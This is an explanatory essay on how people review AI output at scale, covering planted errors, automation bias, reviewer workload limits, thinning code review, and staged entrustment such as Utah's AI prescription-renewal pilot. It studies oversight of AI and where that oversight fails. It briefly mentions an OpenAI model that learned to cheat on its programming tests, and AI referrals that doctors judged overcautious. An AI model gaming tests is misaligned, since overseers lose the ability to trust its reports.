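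Other experiments are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. Sensitivity here means the ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue, not a greater readiness to say "cancer".

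More false alarms would matter less in much AI review than in cancer screening, where one may bring a healthy woman back for further tests. A reviewer who wrongly suspects a clause can check it against the client's email in two minutes. But if she has nothing reliable to check against, she may "correct" an answer that was right, as the recruiters did.

Planted errors can also solve the pay problem. Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they catch, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails. Using the figures above, suppose the employer plants an error in 2% of the outputs and a reviewer who checks catches 80% of these errors. A bonus of $62.50 per catch then just covers the $1 cost of each check. The employer pays an average of $1 per output, plus the cost of making the planted errors, whether the AI is right 90% or 99.9%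 of the time.

So far this is mostly theory. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on survey and protein data with simulated reviewers, who responded to money exactly as the model assumes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) provides some evidence from people. Unequal rewards helped participants detect rare targets, but how often a target appeared still had a stronger effect than how much it was worth.

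A planted error must look like a real one, or reviewers will learn to spot the plants and check everything else less carefully. It must also stay out of the finished work. Evans and colleagues gave their inserted mammograms fictitious names and blocked them from official interpretation, and a law firm would need an equally reliable way to remove a false clause that the reviewer missed. Since most professionals are salaried, a firm is more likely to count the catches in a performance appraisal than to pay $62.50 for each.

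An employer could also pay reviewers for visible steps, such as opening every case that a draft cites. Software can cheaply record which cases a reviewer opens, so the employer would know if a reviewer opened none of them, but not whether the reviewer read the ones they opened.

### Errors that look like good work

AI output can be as fluent when it is wrong as when it is right, so a reviewer may have no reason to stop at the passage with the error. Researchers have measured the consequences by giving professionals AI advice with deliberate errors.

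*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had taken a course in using AI. For half of them, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice. Training did not fully protect them, though they must have rejected some of the bad advice to score as well as they did. An AI that is wrong in half its cases is much worse than most systems that hospitals would use. If the prevalence effect applies here, doctors would probably catch a smaller share of the errors from a better system.

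Explaining an AI's advice does not necessarily help reviewers catch its errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. When clinicians also saw a picture of which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by about nine points. The difference between the two declines was too small to distinguish from chance.

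Experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%.

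One remedy is to have reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs on 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. People who had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it copied fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation together. They also liked these designs less and still accepted some bad advice.

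Reviewers rely less on an AI's answer when they give their own before seeing it, which can make their decisions better or worse. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings first were less likely to agree with the tool, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first therefore suits tasks on which the reviewer's own answer is fairly reliable.

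A reviewer who does the whole task first also saves no time by using AI. A shorter version may keep much of the benefit. The solicitor in the bakery example did not need to draft her own lease. If she had written down "leave after three years, six months' notice" before opening the draft and then looked for those two terms, the twelve months would have stood out.

Another remedy is to mark the passages most likely to be wrong, but this works only if the marks are in the right places. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers AI-written code. The programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes when the code had highlights on the parts that a separate model predicted a programmer would need to edit. They did no better than with plain code when the highlights were on the parts to which the AI system itself had assigned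 a low probability. The second kind of highlighting is much easier to produce, so buyers of such a tool should find out which kind it uses.

Marks can also draw attention away from anything unmarked. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which is efficient only if confident predictions are nearly always right.

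### When the system knows more than the reviewer

An attentive reviewer with good incentives can still lack the knowledge to recognize an error. This is unusual in an ordinary apprenticeship, where the supervisor has the role because she knows more than the trainee, but it is becoming common in the review of AI output.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a comparison in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with access to reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

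Such physicians may still be useful as reviewers, because these figures measure how well they diagnose, and a reviewer does not have to reach the right answer alone. She has to correct more errors than she introduces. Suppose the system diagnoses 100 hard cases and gets 83 right. If the reviewer corrects seven of the 17 wrong answers but replaces nine of the right ones with errors, 81 patients end up with the right diagnosis instead of 83.

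Right answers outnumber wrong ones by almost five to one, so a reviewer improves the results only if she overrules right answers at less than about a fifth of the rate at which she corrects wrong ones. If she corrects 40% of the errors, she must spoil fewer than about 8% of the correct answers. With a system that is right 99% of the time, that limit drops to 0.4%. The simple model of checking doesn't include this danger, because in that model a check never makes a result worse.

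*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

In a study of several hundred radiologists, Alex Moehring of Purdue University and his collaborators found no improvement, on average, when they gave the radiologists an AI tool, even though the tool alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. According to Wharton, the radiologists responded to the tool's predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also didn't account for how often they and the tool were looking at the same evidence. If a radiologist suspects pneumonia from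 a shadow on an X-ray and the tool flags the same shadow, she may count it as two pieces of evidence instead of one.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this mistake in a mathematical model where the value of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to the information a person already has. Moehring concludes that a slightly weaker AI may help people more if it relies on information they haven't seen.

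By the same reasoning, a less accurate reviewer can be useful if she knows something the system doesn't or makes different mistakes. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) gives an example with the roles reversed. The tool was only 75% accurate on X-rays of children with brittle bone disease. Radiologists were more accurate without it, but they improved further when they used it, and most of the time when they changed an answer to agree with the tool, the change was correct. The tool had detected things they had overlooked, even though it was less accurate overall. This does not prove that a less accurate human reviewer would do the same for an AI, but it shows that comparing their accuracy scores is not enough to tell whether the reviewer would help.

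A generalist can catch some kinds of error better than others. She may never have thought of the rare disease that the system names, but she can see that the blood result it relies on belongs to a different patient. She may know that the patient stopped taking a drug last week and told only her. She can check facts like these without being a better diagnostician than the system. Finding a diagnosis surprising is a much weaker reason to reject it, because the right answer in the hardest cases is often surprising. A reviewer who overrules the system on instinct will reject many correct answers.

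Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task and when to step in as a skill separate from reviewing or fixing its output. A radiologist who knows which conditions the tool reads well can leave those to it and concentrate on the rest. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* finds that the best policy in its fact-checking task is to automate the cases in which the AI is confident.

For serious decisions, this policy needs a safeguard, because if nobody reads the cases where the system is confident, its errors there will go unnoticed. A hospital could have specialists read a random sample of these cases, recording their own findings before they see the system's, and reserve the generalists for checks against the patient's records. The specialists' time is expensive, but they would need to read only enough cases to estimate how often the system is confidently wrong.

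## When output outgrows the people who check it

Even a careful, motivated reviewer can read only so much in a day. Registered American apprenticeship programmes in the building trades deal with a similar limit by setting a ratio of apprentices to *journeyworkers*, the fully qualified workers in the trade. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the ratio to be "consistent with proper supervision, training, safety, and continuity of employment", and requires the employer to state exactly which job site, department or plant it covers. The US Department of Labor's *Circular 2021-02* (2021) quotes the same clause.

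The federal clause gives no number, but some states do. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry's *Apprenticeship ratios* allows a building site one apprentice for the first journeyworker and one more for every three after that. An electrical contractor could therefore have four apprentices on a site with ten journeyworkers.

Employers often want looser ratios. In 2018 the Canadian province of Ontario moved to one apprentice per qualified worker in every trade that had a ratio, and some of the old ratios had been much stricter. Contractors had complained that those ratios stopped them from hiring young people willing to train, while building unions warned that thinner supervision would make sites more dangerous. Both sides also had money at stake, because apprentices earn less than the qualified workers they might replace.

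No rule like the apprentice ratio limits how much AI output one person may sign off, and the number of AI systems would be a poor basis for one. The number of apprentices is a fair guide to how much work needs checking because each apprentice can wire only so many rooms in a day, but a single AI system might draft one contract a day or a thousand. A useful ratio for AI would have to compare the amount of output with the time people have to review it.

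### Reviewer hours and output

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this comparison as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of outputs in a period, *L* is the reviewer time that each one needs, and *C* is the total reviewer time available. When the left side is larger, reviewers have to leave some outputs unread or read them less carefully.

Suppose a solicitor has 20 hours a week to check contracts and each takes her 30 minutes, so she can check 40. Her firm then buys an AI system and starts producing 120 contracts a week, which would take 60 hours to check. She can either check a third of them properly or spend ten minutes on each.

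A more accurate AI helps less than one might expect, because a correct contract takes as long to read as a faulty one. Suppose 10% of the old contracts contained an error, only 5% of the new ones do, and the solicitor catches 80% of the errors in the contracts she reads properly. There used to be four errors a week, of which she missed 0.8 on average. Now there are six. If she reads a third of the contracts, she catches 1.6 errors a week on average and the other 4.4 reach clients.

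In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications companies submit to a regulator and better screening halves the regulator's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half (3 × ½ = 1.5). But sound approvals roughly triple, so each approved product is only about half as likely to be harmful. Naito replies that where errors can do severe harm, the absolute number of failures is what counts. That is hard to accept if the extra products are medicines that save lives, but more reasonable if most of the extra output does little good.

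There is some evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Naito nonetheless calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. An institution could estimate its own limit by plotting each reviewer's workload against errors found later, then keep workloads below the point where errors start to rise.

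Hiring more reviewers only delays the problem if output keeps compounding. By Naito's formula, when the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the problem by 2.6 years, and even permanently cutting the load by 95% delays it by only 11.4 years. AI output can grow much faster. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that daily changes to the main code repository at Anthropic, an AI developer, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At that pace output doubles about every five weeks, so doubling the number of reviewers would delay the problem by about five weeks.

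Naito would therefore limit how much work enters review. This is difficult for a patent office, which cannot stop people from filing. Japan's patent office received about 2.7 times as many applications in December 2025 as in November, a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting. A law firm could set a limit more easily because it produces the contracts itself and could refuse to generate more than its solicitors can read. Such a limit would be the nearest equivalent of the trades' ratio, but a firm that bought the system to produce more contracts has an obvious reason not to adopt one.

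### Does a person have to check the checker?

Most firms would rather have a second AI check the first. Naito objects that any system that can make mistakes must be checked too, because a person is accountable for the result. A third AI would also need checking, so the chain ends only with a human reviewer, whose time is limited.

The objection shows that somebody needs good grounds for trusting the last checker, but she can get them by reading a random sample of what the checker has passed instead of all of it. If she carefully reads 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand of the rest contain an error she would recognise. That takes her the same time whether the AI checker passed 30,000 outputs or three million. Supervisors of people already rely on something similar. A senior auditor repeats few of the juniors' tests,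 and nobody rechecks every judgment the senior makes.

Naito's argument is stronger as a point about accountability. An AI checker can't be held responsible for a careless test the way a junior auditor can. When a rule requires a qualified person to make sure each document has been checked, as the Upper Tribunal expected of the immigration solicitor, that person can't defend a failure to check one document by pointing to a clean sample of others.

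A second AI may also make the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss a fifth of the errors and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of the errors get past both. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share could be close to 20%. A person who reads a sample of the output can discover these shared misses, but only for errors they can recognise.

### What happened to code review

Software is the best-measured case. Developers submit each change as a *pull request*, which a colleague traditionally reads before anyone merges it into the program. The platforms they use record who reviewed each request, what the reviewer wrote, and whether someone later reversed the change.

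*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal after ten months, and by then AI had written about 90% of the requests.

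| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments each month, but approved about twice as many requests as before without commenting. The requests had also become longer.

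The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and across the company it fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they cannot rule out slower damage, since reversals miss unnoticed bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. The number of reversals per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. This is a mild version of Naito's example, in which the failure rate falls but the total number of failures rises.

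The company was unusually favourable ground, with no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools, but human review has thinned elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had written on code in early 2024. For code with no trace of AI the figure was 46%, so it seems that reviewers are giving less attention to their colleagues' own work as well. (Some of the AI use may have left no trace.)

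*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Requests from people who had contributed little to the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. In an apprenticeship, by contrast, supervisors most closely check the people who know the work least. The evidence is mixed, however. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds.

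Slow human stages may also explain why so much of the extra code never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more sets of code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of them did not rise.

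Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code and launching apps. They infer this from the pattern across stages and did not time the reviewers. Part of the gap could have another cause, such as developers putting more changes into each release. If review is the bottleneck, people are at least still holding some work back until they have checked it.

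One response would be to let only senior people approve AI-assisted work. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon was about to do this after a series of outages on its shopping site. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), a senior vice president had reportedly written that more senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says that reports of new approval requirements are false, and that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* had seen two versions of a document prepared for the meeting about the outages, and that the later one did not include a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" that was in the earlier one.

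Other organisations have confirmed similar rules. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, requires each change to have the backing of two *committers*, developers with approval rights, one of whom can be the author. Anyone who submits code they do not understand risks losing committer status, whether or not AI wrote it. GitLab's *Operating Principles* requires two reviewers from the relevant specialty until new code is stable, regardless of who or what wrote it. Neither rule adds reviewer hours. If a company reserved AI-assisted changes for its senior engineers, *C* in Naito's inequality would shrink to the hours of a small group, and their approvals might soon become as quick and silent as those He and colleagues counted.

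### A sign-off too fast to be a check

The American health insurer Cigna is an extreme example of quick approval. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes a system called PXDX, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and procedures Cigna accepted for it. When the two did not match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with others. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

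Those denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 70 doctors working full time for the two months. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors were not checking individual cases.

Cigna denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said that the tool was simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the review came after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. If matching the codes was enough to decide a claim, Cigna could have described the denials as automatic and named someone to answer for the list. A doctor's signature suggests to the patient that a doctor has considered the case.

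### Ways to avoid reading everything

Most organisations can't read all their AI output, so they have to choose what to read. The simplest method is to read a random sample, which gives an unbiased estimate of how often the system fails. Some schemes check everything at first and move to samples later, as Utah does with AI prescription renewals.

Reviewing a sample of outputs is much better for measuring errors than for preventing them. A reviewer who reads one output in ten can catch at most about a tenth of the errors. Even a low error rate can be too high when the volume is large. In a repository that takes in 30,000 changes a day, one error in a thousand would mean 30 bad changes a day. To show that serious errors occur less than once in 100,000 outputs, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 outputs without finding one, and start again when the developer replaces the model. If they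 notice only half of the errors, they would have to read twice as many outputs.

An organisation can also send people only the cases that need them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* favours automating the cases where the AI is confident, but raises a doubt about how long human review of the rest will help. In its fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, sending the uncertain statements to people made the results clearly more accurate than full automation. The economists then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy still sent some statements to people, but the gain over full automation was negligible. The participants were untrained members of the public, so specialists would probably remain useful for longer.

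Anthropic's Claude Code team, which builds a programming tool, uses risk to decide how much human review a change needs. Wang describes a classifier that requires zero, one or two human approvals depending on what could go wrong, though some parts of the code always need a person. Before that, automatic tests run and AI agents look for bugs. The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

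From June to September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to reverse fell by more than 40%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a company that sells the tool, and several things changed at once. The total number of reversed changes could also have risen. If the volume had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reversed a fifth more changes than before.

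Routing by risk requires someone to know where the risks are. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 68% said their reviewers do not consistently know which changes need a closer look. Identifying those changes may get harder as people read less of the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody has a complete picture of its code in their head any more.

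AI can also review the output first and point out problems for a person to consider. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations have AI agents review code that the same agents wrote, which makes shared blind spots likely. (CodeRabbit, the survey's sponsor, sells AI code review.) The Claude Code team tries to reduce this risk by giving the second agent a fresh context, so it does not start from the first agent's reasoning, and by having other agents vote on each suspected bug.

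Using AI as a first reader also creates work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether the AI's comments on a pull request are valid. The study found no sign that AI review had removed the difficulty of keeping up with volume. Its interviews suggest that teams often adopt AI review because they are already overloaded, so the finding does not show that the tools fail to help.

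Automatic tests avoid most of this work, because a computer can run thousands of them on every change without becoming less reliable as the volume grows. But a test covers only what its writer thought of. Code can pass its tests and still not do the job, as happened when the OpenAI model learned to cheat on its programming tests.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from stated assumptions by fixed rules, so nobody has to read the steps to verify them. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the arguments in the rest themselves or wait for someone to formalise them. Retraction Watch (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts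 the next day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that proof checkers reject.

Even after a machine has checked a proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem. Reading the statement usually takes far less time than reading the proof, which is why machine checking can save so much work in mathematics.

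Much professional work can't be checked against a formal statement, but parts of it can. Once somebody has entered the bakery owner's six months as a required term, software can compare it with the notice clause in every draft. Software can also search a database of judgments for each case a lawyer cites, which would probably have caught the false citations in the immigration case. A lawyer still has to read each real case to determine whether it supports the argument.

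## Relaxing supervision as trust is earned

Organisations that cannot read all of an AI system's output could also check less once the work has proved reliable, as supervisors do with trainees. A solicitor who has read forty sound leases by the same junior will probably read the forty-first more quickly. Medical educators use the term *entrustment* for the decision to let someone do a given task with less supervision. They have written down how to make that decision, and some researchers, companies and officials now want to decide in a similar way when to supervise AI less.

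### How hospitals entrust trainees

Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, set out the method in *Entrustability of professional activities and competency-based training* (2005). Training programmes already listed general competencies such as communication, but a supervisor has to decide whether a particular resident can handle a particular task. Ten Cate therefore divided the work into units that a supervisor can hand over one at a time. For example, Kwan and colleagues defined managing a patient with chest pain as one such unit for first-year doctors in Sydney.

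For each task, a trainee moves through five levels. The trainee first watches, then does the task with a supervisor in the room, then with one who can come quickly, and then alone. At the fifth level, they supervise others. A resident may be at the fourth level for renewing a blood-pressure prescription but at the second for draining fluid from around a lung.

Supervisors also judge more than skill. In *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision* (2020), ten Cate and Chen list capability, integrity, reliability, humility and agency. Humility here includes knowing one's limits and asking for help. These qualities matter because the supervisor has seen only a few of the trainee's cases. A resident who has treated twenty patients well may find something new to her in the twenty-first, and the supervisor relies on her to notice this, call him, and tell him the truth if it goes wrong.

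Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, apply entrustment to the AI tools that medical schools use. They rank uses by how much harm an unreviewed error would do, regardless of how advanced the technology is. Formatting a handout is near the bottom of their scale, and helping a committee judge students' competence is at the top. They leave unreviewed decisions about grades or admissions off the scale because they consider these unsuitable for AI at present. They also cite a proposal by Gin and colleagues to judge AI tools by their ability, integrity and benevolence.

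The main caution about relaxing supervision of AI is that supervisors come to trust trainees partly because trainees learn from correction and remain accountable for what they do. An AI system arguably does neither, and it may get worse without warning when its developer updates it.

### A licence for clinical AI

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (2025), Eric Bressman and colleagues propose licensing clinical AI somewhat as American states license doctors. A system would practise under clinicians' supervision before working more independently. In an article quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Bressman notes that medicine adopted common standards to protect patients from "uneven training and unproven practitioners", and argues that AI needs them too.

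Under the proposal, liability would move from the clinician to the developer as the system became more autonomous. A clinician who checks each recommendation can stop a bad one, so it is reasonable to hold her liable if she doesn't. Once she no longer sees the recommendations, the developer has far more control over whether they are safe. The proposal would also give developers a reason not to seek autonomy too early, since they would pay for more of the resulting harm.

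The difficult cases are at intermediate levels of autonomy, where a clinician nominally checks the AI's output but has too little time to do it properly. If liability depends on the official level of autonomy, she could be liable for errors she had no real chance to catch.

A draft law in Utah tries to address this by defining what counts as a check. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted it on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must be able to change or reject it. A review would not qualify if the clinician read only a sample, read the output after it reached the patient, or had too many outputs or too little time.

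For systems that act before a clinician reviews their output, the draft would let patients bring malpractice suits against whoever controls the system, as they could against a doctor. This includes the developer and could include a hospital that configures the system, and a patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. A developer's liability would therefore rise sharply once clinicians stop reviewing output beforehand, whereas Bressman and colleagues describe a more gradual shift.

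### The Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice* (2026), by Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, describes software that would apply entrustment to AI in ordinary professional work. The system learns from the work of one directing professional and has a separate level of autonomy for each skill.

| Tier | What the AI may do | What the professional does |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Watch people work, without producing anything | Guides the system |
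| Sandbox | Write drafts that have no outside effect | Reviews all of them |
| Draft | Prepare work for use | Approves each piece before use |
| Autonomous | Do the task alone | Steps in when something unusual happens |

The move from observation to the sandbox needs only a person's approval. For later promotions, the software groups the AI's outputs into windows of equal size and calculates what share of each window the professional had to correct. If *ρ*ₜ is that share in the latest window, promotion requires

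*ρ*ₜ < *ρ*ₜ₋₃ and *ρ*ₜ ≤ *τ*,

where *ρ*ₜ₋₃ is the share three windows earlier and *τ* is a limit set in advance. If the organisation has a reliable automatic quality score, enough of the outputs must also pass that. A person then has to authorise the promotion.

The software automatically moves a skill down a tier when the correction rate rises too far or when requests become too unlike earlier ones. It makes sense to withdraw trust more easily than to grant it, because unnecessary review usually does less harm than a serious error.

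Suppose a law firm uses the system to draft notice clauses, with 100 drafts in each window and a limit of 5%. The supervising solicitor corrects 12 drafts in the first window, then 9, 6 and 4 in the next three. The system can now be promoted if she approves.

The same numbers could appear if the drafts had stayed just as bad and the solicitor had grown tired of reading them. Weber and Taneja recognise this risk and recommend planting errors from time to time to see whether the reviewer is still checking. But their requirement that the correction rate fall makes the problem worse, since the rate also falls when a reviewer loses interest. The requirement also suits a learner better than a tool that is already good at the task, because a system that needed two corrections per 100 drafts from the beginning and stayed at that rate would not qualify.

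Once the AI works alone, the professional looks only at unusual cases, so quality could fall for some time without the correction rate rising. A firm would need to keep reading a random sample of all the AI's work, including the kinds it no longer routinely checks.

The design does partly answer Patil and colleagues' point about learning. The software stores each correction and retrieves it when a similar request comes in, so the professional's advice can change the output within hours without retraining, but the design does not make the AI accountable to anyone.

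Weber and Taneja tested parts of the system with 40 to 60 requests in each condition, using one language model to score another's answers. The average score, out of 1, rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received structured material on the professional's methods. It fell to 0.930 on requests about a new topic, and the score for giving a clear next step fell much further, to 0.770. A different way of generating answers brought the average back to 0.957. This suggests that separate scores can reveal a decline that an average hides. Nobody has tested whether the promotion rule promotes the right systems.

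### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing staged trust on real patients. In October 2025, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its Division of Professional Licensing signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI system renews prescriptions. State law lets the office suspend enforcement of particular rules for a limited time to study how an AI product performs. The service opened in January 2026. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

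The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all the parties signed even though it is titled a draft. The system may renew an existing prescription for any of about 190 listed medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances.

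A patient who has run out of blood-pressure tablets proves her identity online and photographs the bottle. The system compares it with a national record of prescriptions, then asks her about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health. It recommends renewal if her answers fit the guidelines and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can also send a renewal back to a doctor.

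The agreement sets out three phases. In phase one, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly and doctors review every one afterwards. In phase three, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals each month.

Each group of medicines in Utah's pilot must now reach 250 prescriptions before moving from phase one to phase two, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must still approve the move, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The state changed this rule from the signed agreement, which set one count of 250 patients for the whole pilot. Published accounts of phase one differ. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), by Michelle Mello of Stanford, gives the first 250 patients, as the agreement did, while JD Supra's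 *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

The change was a clear improvement, because a total of 250 reviews would have averaged little more than one for each of the roughly 190 medicines on the list.

The agreement also requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the system, but it sets no minimum. Utah has been stricter with newer pilots in which AI can start a treatment, such as a cream for mild acne. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. To move to the next stage, the system must reach at least 95% agreement with doctors over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition, such as pregnancy, that should have ruled out the prescription.

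#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The signatories complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and argued that renewing a prescription is a medical decision. A doctor has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the patient has side effects and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without this assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

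The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal. This was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it did little to answer the board's concern about renewals without a doctor, which the later phases would allow. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

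Two weeks later, the office conceded part of the board's case in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It acknowledged that the national prescription record lacks recent laboratory results and doctors' notes. A patient's kidney function, for instance, may have worsened without any sign of it in the record. The office also accepted that such information matters most in long-term illness, which most of the renewals treat.

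The office nevertheless recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records or have a free video consultation. It reasoned that many patients have no regular doctor and that ordinary renewals often get little individual attention. The comparison with ordinary renewals is fair, though the office admitted that national data on how carefully doctors check them are limited.

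The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, which has since come off the list. It proposed adding conditions for several other drugs. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the system would have to ask about bleeding and planned operations, and the patient would have to see a doctor after about 90 days.

#### How often the doctors agreed

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewal in about 720 and passed about 280 to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with about 655 of them (91%) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 65. Doctors thought the system was right to pass on about 193 of the 280 cases (69%) and overcautious in the rest. Overall, the first doctor agreed with the system in about 85% of cases.

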